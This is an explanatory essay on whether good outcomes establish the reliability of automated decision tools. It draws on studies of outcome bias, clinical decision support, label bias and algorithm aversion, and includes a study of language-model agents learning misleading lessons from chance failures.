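# Whether good outcomes from automated decision tools establish their reliability

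## What is being judged when a decision tool is judged by its results?

An automated decision tool is software that makes a decision, or that gives a person a prediction or recommendation to decide with. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use a computed risk score when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Hospitals run software that scans records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some lenders use machine learning to estimate whether an applicant will repay. The people who pay for these tools want to know whether they are reliable, and the easiest evidence to get is what has happened since the tool came into use.

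In an invented example, an emergency department installs a tool that recommends whether each patient should go home or stay in. Over the first few weeks, 60 patients go home on its advice, and none of them returns in crisis within a week. The head of the department concludes that the tool is reliable. That may be right, but it takes several steps of inference to get from the health of those 60 patients to the reliability of the tool.

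### Output, decision, outcome and process

The output is what the tool produces in one case, such as a risk score of 2% or the recommendation "send home". The decision is what someone then does, which may or may not match the output. The outcome is what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient recovers or later collapses. The general process that produces the outputs includes the software, the data it receives and the way people supply that data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example of how far that process can extend. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician carries it out. The action is wrong, though no single component appears to have failed.

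A large trial in Kenya shows how differently a tool can score at each step. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who deliver much of the country's primary care) to work with or without a language model built into the patient record. The tool's outputs scored well. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers' decisions were more mixed, as they followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In a separate review of 2,000 consultations, officers with the tool were more likely to have written an appropriate treatment plan.

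Patient outcomes barely differed between the groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. The trial therefore supports calling the tool a success when it is judged by its advice alone, but its benefit to patients remains unproven.

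### Reliability is a tendency

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability means little until someone has stated what counts as a failure, under what conditions the system will operate, and what the evidence is. The department head has stated none of these. We don't know, for example, whether keeping a healthy patient in overnight counts as a failure, or whether the claim covers children or next winter.

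A decision tool's reliability is its tendency to give good enough results when people use it for a stated purpose under stated conditions, including in cases it has not met yet. Because reliability is a tendency, no single outcome can be reliable or unreliable. The cases not yet met matter most here, because anyone deciding whether to keep the tool cares about future patients, and a track record contains only the outcomes or correct outputs the tool has accumulated so far.

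*The Safety Illusion*, a set of slides for new and experienced drivers by Microsoft Research computer scientist Eric Horvitz, assumes that each session of texting at the wheel carries a 1% chance of a major crash. Any one session will end well 99 times in 100, so the driver will feel that texting is pretty safe, even though the risk is the same on every trip, including those that end well. Over 50 sessions, if the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a major crash is 0.99^50, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one.

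Some researchers want "reliability" to cover more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average success rate hides most of what matters about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. It divides reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (holding up when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches performance) and safety (limits on how bad the failures get). Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time can differ in all four respects. For example, one may fail on a known kind of task, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails at random. The narrower sense can cover much of this if "good enough results" depends on how severe the failures are as well as how many there are.

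### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who saw a decision as a bet, to be judged by the stakes and the odds. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the distinction with poker, where the right play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%, and a player who always makes it will still lose many hands.

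The two distinctions combine to give four cases. The labels below come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. The driving examples are invented.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: a rested driver puts the phone away and gets home. | Bad beat: a truck with failed brakes hits that same careful driver. |
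| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: a driver texts all the way home and arrives unharmed. | Just deserts: a driver texts, misses the slowing traffic and runs into it. |

Mark Otto and MinJae Lee, who wrote the column, think the dumb-luck cell does the most damage, because the decision gets rewarded before anyone notices it was poor. They recommend auditing good outcomes as carefully as bad ones, which few organisations do. People tend to rate a decision by how it turned out even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, a habit psychologists call outcome bias.

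Baron and Hershey allow two legitimate uses of outcomes as evidence about decisions. If an observer cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a reasonable first hint that something was wrong with the decision. Over a sequence of similar decisions, outcomes can also reveal probabilities that nobody knew beforehand, just as drawing cards from a strange deck gradually reveals how many of them are red. A decision tool produces such a sequence, for example sixty discharges, and the dispute is over what underlying probabilities those outcomes reflect.

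### The vocabulary of performance

Accuracy, loosely, is the share of cases in which a tool's output turns out correct. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define it more strictly as the probability that the tool will correctly label a new case drawn from the same source as past cases. The success rate in a sample of past cases is then an estimate of accuracy, and it may be badly off if the sample is small or unrepresentative.

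In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as a case study. They applied the model to 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and counted any estimate of 10% or more as an alarm.

| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
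|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 414 correct alarms | 164 false positives |
| **No alarm** | 20 false negatives | 296 correct all-clears |

A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a real case that the model misses. The model classified 710 of 894 cases correctly, an accuracy of 79%. It missed fewer than 5% of the malignant tumours but raised false alarms for more than a third of the benign ones, a difference that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

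In the emergency department, the alarm is a recommendation that the patient stay in. A false negative is a patient who goes home and then has a crisis, and a false positive is a patient who takes up a bed but would have been fine without it. The record of 60 discharges could have revealed only false negatives, because it leaves out anyone the tool kept in needlessly.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs among the cases in question when nobody uses the tool. Among the women in the ADNEX study, 49% had a malignant tumour, an unusually high base rate for a medical test. Suppose instead that 10 people in 1,000 have some illness. A tool that tells everyone they don't have it will be right 990 times, an accuracy of 99%, but will miss all 10 people who are ill. An accuracy figure is almost impossible to interpret without a base rate, and the example of the 60 patients does not yet include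 one.

Two further properties matter for the many tools that produce a probability instead of a yes or no. One is discrimination, which is how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. Suppose a tool scores five patients. The two who go on to have a crisis had scores of 30% and 8%, and the three who stay well had scores of 20%, 5% and 2%. Matching each sick patient with each well one makes six pairs. The sick patient has the higher score in five of them, so discrimination is 5/6, or about 0.83. Statisticians call this number the AUC, for "area under the curve". It is 0.5 for a tool that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91.

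Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten of them should have the condition. ADNEX did less well on this measure, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. A tool can rank patients well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. But no woman's score could then exceed 1%, so at the 10% threshold the tool would advise against the more extensive operation even for women almost certain to have cancer.

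### Predicting well and deciding well

Van Calster and colleagues say bluntly that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a tool should be used to make decisions. Acting on a predicted probability requires a threshold, and the clinicians they consulted about ADNEX gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A woman with a predicted 20% risk of malignancy would have the extensive operation under some of those thresholds but not others.

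Knowing who is at risk is also different from knowing whom an action would help. One patient might have a 40% risk of a crisis, which a hospital bed would reduce to 38%, while another has a 15% risk, which a bed would reduce to 3%. A tool that predicts risk perfectly would rank the first patient higher, but the bed would help the second far more. Liu and colleagues argue that much of the disappointment with predictive tools comes from this confusion, because developers test the tools on how well they predict, while institutions buy them to improve outcomes. Results in education are accordingly mixed. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's system for flagging likely school dropouts suggested weak effects or none.

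An accurate tool may also fail to improve the decisions of the people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+); the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People working with those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people without them. Many users left out important symptoms, and many did not include the model's correct suggestions in their final answer. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the missing facts from users, but only a test with real users could show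 how much better.

### What could explain the sixty

The emergency department's record may reflect skill, with the tool identifying the patients who would come to harm and keeping them in. It may also reflect luck, if the tool occasionally misses a dangerous case and none came in during these few weeks. Or the cases may have been easy. If the 60 patients had sprained ankles and mild fevers, nearly all of them would have been fine whatever anyone advised, and deciding at random would have produced the same record.

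Some failures may also have been missed, because a patient who collapses may go to a different hospital or come back on the ninth day. Conditions may have been favourable, with a quiet season, full staffing and family doctors who could see people the next morning. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the count of 60 would be the same under any of them.

If the doctors quietly kept in patients who looked ill, whatever the screen recommended, the tool's worst advice never led to a discharge and never entered the record. Amstat News describes a real case of this kind from duck-hunting management in the United States. In a dry year with few ducks, the model that officials used for setting hunting rules prescribed another generous season, and the technical team agreed. The team later learned that none of the bodies setting the actual rules had adopted the full season offered.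 Otto and Lee leave open whether the result was a deserved win or dumb luck.

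## Why do good outcomes persuade people so easily?

The department head inferred directly from 60 healthy patients that the tool was reliable. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly in judgments about human decision-makers rather than software. They have found that people make it even when the outcome tells them nothing new.

### Five experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read one version in which the operation succeeds and another, placed well apart from the first, in which the man dies. They rated each decision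 from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with a reminder to judge the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, and all four had rated successes higher.

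Readers of a medical story could suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he took the safe $200. They rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

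The fourth experiment returned to surgery and ruled out more alternative explanations. Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician had no information beyond theirs and did not perform the operation, and they counted only students who said outcomes should not affect their ratings. The bias was smaller but still present. These students also rated the physician's likely future competence 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after good outcomes. Of the ratings in these studies, this one comes closest to a judgement of reliability because it concerns future cases. Some students who thought outcomes should count treated luck as a personal trait, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

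In the last experiment, 111 students in Baron's class on decision making imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won them $20 each and a black card nothing. One deck was half red and half black, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. The classmate who drew black and lost therefore made a better decision than the one who drew red and won. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them in future and only 1 became less willing, while 3 became more willing to let the loser choose and 12 became less willing.

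Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons for the bias. Judging decisions by their results is often a useful rule of thumb, and people may use it in cases where it does not apply. An outcome also draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk seem more important. Baron and Hershey tested the second idea with 41 students, who rated how important various arguments were to each decision. The ratings shifted with the outcome when a physician had made the decision but not when the patient had. The bias appeared in both cases, so attention can explain only part of it.

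### Replications

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Their average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues calculated that the differences for the same two cases in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but the studies had different designs, so the comparison is loose.

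*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 US adults, included a harsher test in which the operation that succeeded carried an 8% risk of death and the one that failed carried only 2%. People rated the failed operation lower, at 0.88 against 1.66, although it had been the safer choice. The gap reappeared when the researchers asked again later (1.04 against 1.64).

Nearly all the students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment thought outcomes should not count, but only 44 people in the online sample used for Aiyer and colleagues' replication agreed. Those 44 still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others seem to have judged by results deliberately.

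Neither bypass study included people who heard no outcome, so the ratings don't show whether success raised people's opinion of a decision or failure lowered it. The card experiment did have a baseline, and it showed that good outcomes themselves persuade some people. Students stated their willingness to hand over the choice before they learned what the classmate had done. Counting both orders of play, 18 of the 56 students who saw wins became more willing and 1 became less willing.

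### When the outcome is real evidence

A defender of the department head could reply that these experiments removed the best reason for looking at outcomes, which is that outcomes can indicate what the decider knew. In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) reasons that a patient's death raises an observer's own estimate of how dangerous the operation was. If the surgeon's information resembled the observer's, it is also rational for the observer to raise their estimate of how dangerous the operation looked to the surgeon.

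Even a single outcome is some evidence of a tool's reliability, but a bad outcome can be much stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose half of the triage tools on the market harm 1 in 100 of the patients they send home, the other half harm 5 in 100, and a hospital cannot tell which kind it has bought. If the first patient sent home comes to harm, the probability that the hospital has the worse kind rises from 50% to 83%. If the first patient is fine, it falls only to 49%. Patients sent home by either kind of tool are nearly always fine, so one healthy patient is very weak evidence of which kind the hospital has, though many healthy patients together can be stronger evidence.

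Baron and Hershey accept the defence, and they designed their experiments so that it would not apply. They stated the probabilities, used a roulette wheel, and told students that the physician knew no more than they did. They concede that some students may not have believed them, but answer that disbelief without a good reason would itself bias the judgement. The experiments show that people keep applying the rule when its justification no longer holds, but not that the rule is a bad one elsewhere.

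The two researchers later used this point to criticise other people's studies, arguing in 1992 that research on judgement by outcomes had failed to show a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". It is correct that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, even though bad decisions lead to bad outcomes. The objection is weaker as a point about probability, because a bad outcome makes a bad decision more likely whenever bad decisions produce such outcomes more often than good ones do. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias.

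The department head's position is closer to that of the defender's observer than to that of the students. A hospital often cannot see how a tool arrived at its recommendation, and the company selling it has an interest in making it look good. Baron and Hershey think outcomes deserve most attention when there is little else to go on and the decider may have a motive to mislead. The case for relying on outcomes weakens as other information comes in. If the hospital already has a sound test of the tool on several thousand similar patients, a few good weeks should hardly change anyone's mind.

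### Lucky escapes

A good outcome can persuade people even when it comes with evidence of danger. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) study near misses, events in which chance helped avert failure. They argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because managers count near misses as successes. When they asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager, participants gave about the same rating whether the mission had escaped disaster by luck or plainly succeeded, and a lower one only when it had failed.

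In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. A history of near misses can make a hazard feel less dangerous without changing the odds people calculate.

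A near miss can make people less cautious or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined hazards such as hurricanes and storms threatening oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

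Suppose the emergency department's tool sends home a man with early sepsis, and his daughter, a nurse, happens to visit that evening and gets him treated. He never returns in crisis, so the department still counts 60 good outcomes out of 60. Anyone who sees only that count will feel reassured, even though the daughter's story would make them worry about the tool. A count of good outcomes records near misses as ordinary successes, so its readers have no chance to interpret them for themselves.

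### Dropping a tool after it errs

People can also abandon a good tool because of a few bad results. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Seeing the algorithm perform made people less likely to choose it, even when they saw it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after both made the same mistake.

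Good outcomes may persuade people easily because people expect too much of algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews research in which people often assumed that algorithms performed almost perfectly, then quickly lost trust after an error, whether serious or trivial. It also reports that experts in the relevant field often resist algorithms more than other people do.

Later work complicates the idea of a general aversion to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if people start out trusting algorithms and turn against them after seeing them fail.

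Conversations with chatbots seem to follow that pattern. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. People relied heavily on the models at first, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of error. With feedback after each question, people went along with the accurate models 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the accurate models 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48% of the time. In a separate comparison with feedback, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

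The experiments by Jones and colleagues also count in favour of judging by results. Participants needed feedback on whether each answer was right to tell a model that was always right from one that was always wrong. Dietvorst's participants had feedback too, but they gave the algorithm's errors more weight than its better overall record.

People sometimes reject good advice for reasons other than past errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the US public failed to follow correct AI advice 45.1% of the time, and a sample from the military academy at West Point 44.4%. The study counted all such cases as algorithm aversion, though some people may have simply trusted their own answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly,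 so allowing small adjustments may be an easy way to reduce the aversion.

### When AI agents learn from luck

Some AI agents now write lessons after each task and read them before the next one. If a task goes badly by chance, the agent may draw a general rule from bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of this with 11 language models and 256 synthetic worlds. Each world was a routine job, such as exporting data, with two tools that cost the same but had different success records. In a sample world, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, too small a drop to justify switching.

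Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary fault. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first. When the better tool had failed by chance, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant and 0.4% when it was a lesson written from a success.

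The lesson was harmful only when combined with the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. In the examples Nakayashiki prints, the misleading lessons advised switching tools after an error within a run, and the model applied that advice in the next session to its first choice in a new run.

Whether all of this counts as error depends on what was in the log. In half the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the effect was 18.1 points. A recent failure in those worlds might be a sign that something had just broken, which is the earlier defence of judging by outcomes. But even there, the lesson gave the model no new reason to switch, because it contained no evidence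 beyond the log and the reported result.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki treats this as a limit on the size of the effect, not as proof that lucky successes are harmless. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain some of the contrast. After a failure, the model has to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, even if nothing was at fault. The models also had a long log showing that the worse tool was worse. The department head has only 60 discharges and no comparison, so there is no such record to weigh against a run of luck.

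Models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Nakayashiki tried two remedies. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Baron and Hershey had recommended much the same exercise for people because they found that knowing about the bias was not enough to remove it. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, with an explicit option to say nothing needed to change, cut the rate to 3.1%. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the study was a fluke, so it is unclear whether the remedies would also stop an agent from noticing that a tool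 had really broken.

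## What is the tool supposed to achieve?

The head of the emergency department has called the triage tool reliable without saying what it is reliable for. The hospital might want it to prevent crises at home, to free beds, or to teach junior doctors which patients to worry about. A tool can do one of these jobs well and another badly, so the claim is incomplete unless it names the purpose.

A usable statement of purpose specifies the outcome that matters, the people and setting, the comparator (what would happen without the tool), and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The department might say that, among adults who arrive with chest pain or fever, the tool should lead to fewer crises within a week of going home than when doctors decide alone, with one missed crisis counting as much as 50 needless overnight stays. That weighting can determine which of two tools the hospital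 should buy.

### Two tools and an exchange rate

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, and 20 of them would have a crisis if they went home. The hospital is choosing between two invented tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients kept in | 300 | 60 |
| Crises caught | 19 | 14 |
| Crises missed | 1 | 6 |
| Needless stays | 281 | 46 |

Tool A catches five more crises than tool B, at the price of 281 − 46 = 235 more needless stays. That is 47 needless stays for each extra crisis caught. To put it as a formula, let one missed crisis be as bad as C needless stays. The errors of tool A then add up to C + 281, and those of tool B to 6C + 46. Tool A does less harm when C + 281 is smaller than 6C + 46, which simplifies to C > 47. (This assumes that a hospital bed prevents the crisis and that all needless stays are equally bad.)

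The table doesn't show whether C is above or below 47. Accuracy doesn't help, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which amounts to setting C at 1. Tool B is right in 94.8% of cases and tool A in 71.8%, but sending everyone home would be right in 98%. Counting good outcomes among discharged patients, as the department head did, hardly separates the tools. Of the patients tool A sends home, 99.9% would be fine, compared with 99.4% for tool B.

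The answer can also change with the baseline. Suppose that without a tool, the doctors would keep 100 patients in and catch 16 of the crises, missing 4 and ordering 84 needless stays. Tool B improves on the doctors only if C is below 19, and tool A only if C is above about 66. Between those values, the hospital should buy neither. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues for comparing a tool with an explicit baseline of what the organisation does now, instead of with a hypothetical optimum.

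Doctors imply a value of C whenever they choose a risk threshold. If a patient's risk of a crisis is p, the expected harm is p × C from sending the patient home and 1 − p from keeping the patient in. At the threshold the two are equal, so C = (1 − p)/p. The clinicians whom Van Calster and colleagues consulted about ovarian tumours gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which imply that a missed cancer is anywhere from 19 times to 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation. A C of 47 corresponds to a threshold of about 2%.

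The right value also depends on the setting. When the wards are full, a needless stay may leave a sicker patient waiting on a trolley, so the same hospital could reasonably prefer tool B in January and tool A in June. These are judgements about what matters to people, and some scientists would rather keep them out of an evaluation. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest including them by assessing scientific work against the purposes it serves.

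### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker gives the most careful version of that idea in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She is mainly concerned with scientific models, such as climate simulations, but means her definitions to apply to other tools as well. Most models contain simplifications known to be false, so it makes little sense to say, as scientists often do, that a good fit with observations confirms the model as a whole. Worse, people who believe a model has been confirmed in general may trust it for the very results that its simplifications distort. Parker proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

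Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A tool is adequate in a single instance if using it that time achieves the purpose. If a climate scientist reaches a correct conclusion with a model that would usually mislead her, the model is still adequate in that instance. A tool is adequate in a context of use if people who use it in that type of situation are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker also calls this "reliability in a type of use". The department's 60 good discharges show at most that the tool was adequate in 60 instances, but the department head wants to know whether it is adequate in its context of use.

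Parker defines a context by its users, their method and the background circumstances. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether the sea will rise past hazardous levels during a hurricane. The context is these forecasters, their usual procedure, a working power supply and a climate like today's. To be adequate, the model has to suit all of these together, as well as the coastline it represents and the goal. A model with very accurate equations can be useless for explanation if its users cannot follow them. A model that amplifies errors in its starting data may fail for one team but succeed for another that estimates the data differently. A triage tool that works where nurses enter blood pressure straight away could likewise fail where they enter it at the end of a shift.

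Joel Katzav objected in 2014 that the view asks for more than anyone can find out about climate models, since nobody can check them against the climate of 2100. He proposed that scientists ask only whether a model's results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that there is no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, though an easier one to meet, and that evaluators who cannot show a model is adequate for one purpose can try a related one that also interests them.

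The reply saves the view, but it is risky advice for a buyer. A hospital that cannot show fewer crises could settle for showing that its tool raises possibilities worth considering, which almost any tool does. To rule this out, the view depends heavily on Parker's condition that the easier purpose must also be of interest.

Parker also considers the objection that her view blames models for other people's failings. The language models that Bean and colleagues tested did well on full scenarios but did not help the members of the public who used them. On her account, the models were adequate for the first use but not the second, and the best remedy might be to change something other than the model. A health service can decide not to offer such a model to the public without settling whether the software or the users are at fault.

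Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data models when the people who generate the data are not the people who use them. Software companies are in a similar position, since a company selling a triage tool to 200 hospitals cannot know the value of C in each of them. That seems a good reason for hospitals to do part of the evaluation themselves, but a weaker reason to stop evaluating tools by their purpose.

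### Predicting cost when the aim was need

An institution with a sensible purpose can still install a tool built for a different one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that a large US academic hospital used to pick patients for a care-management programme, which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The substitution looked harmless because insurers record costs thoroughly and sicker people usually cost more.

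Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with what happened to 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the software predicted health badly. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

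This happens because care for Black patients costs $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Software that predicts these costs correctly will underestimate the needs of Black patients, and more years of accurate predictions would only have made it look more dependable. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

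They also trained new versions on the hospital's data, changing only what each version predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the version that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the version that predicted chronic conditions. The second version was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at the same rates by score alone.

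Total cost was a doubtful target, although the manufacturer could argue for it because the programme was partly meant to save money. Such programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase some other spending, so the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays would have been closer to the aim. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that, after seeing the results, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a much less biased version that combined cost with health.

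Researchers call this problem label bias when the recorded outcome that a tool learns to predict differs systematically from the outcome people care about. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can then make a tool better at predicting the recorded outcome but worse at predicting the real one. Label bias can therefore make it a mistake to give a tool all the available data, as developers usually do on the theory that useless information does no harm.

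Their main example is a tool that predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to commit another crime. But heavy patrols make a new arrest more likely. Including the neighbourhood as an input will therefore make the tool better at predicting arrests but cause it to rank these two people in the wrong order for crime. The general rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it pushes the recorded outcome and the real outcome in opposite directions.

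Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the data from the care-management study. They trained two models to predict cost and checked how many patients with at least three chronic diseases each one found. The model without past costs or demographic details found more of these patients than the model with all the inputs, whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients. The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how each input relates to the real outcome, which is usually unmeasured. In the crime example, the researchers had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions.

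A small sample that records the real outcome may be enough to reveal a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that identified the less biased outcome using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available in the same care-management data. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends that developers and hospitals check what a tool's target measures, and for whom, before using it.

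### One trial, several verdicts

AI Consult, the language model in the Kenyan trial of 103 clinical officers, runs in the background while an officer fills in the patient's record, and it shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer has to read the advice before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, decided when the signal should turn red. In early tests, it turned red too often because of gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, and people begin to ignore a tool that interrupts constantly. Penda therefore made the standard more lenient, in effect deciding how many needless interruptions to accept for each additional mistake caught.

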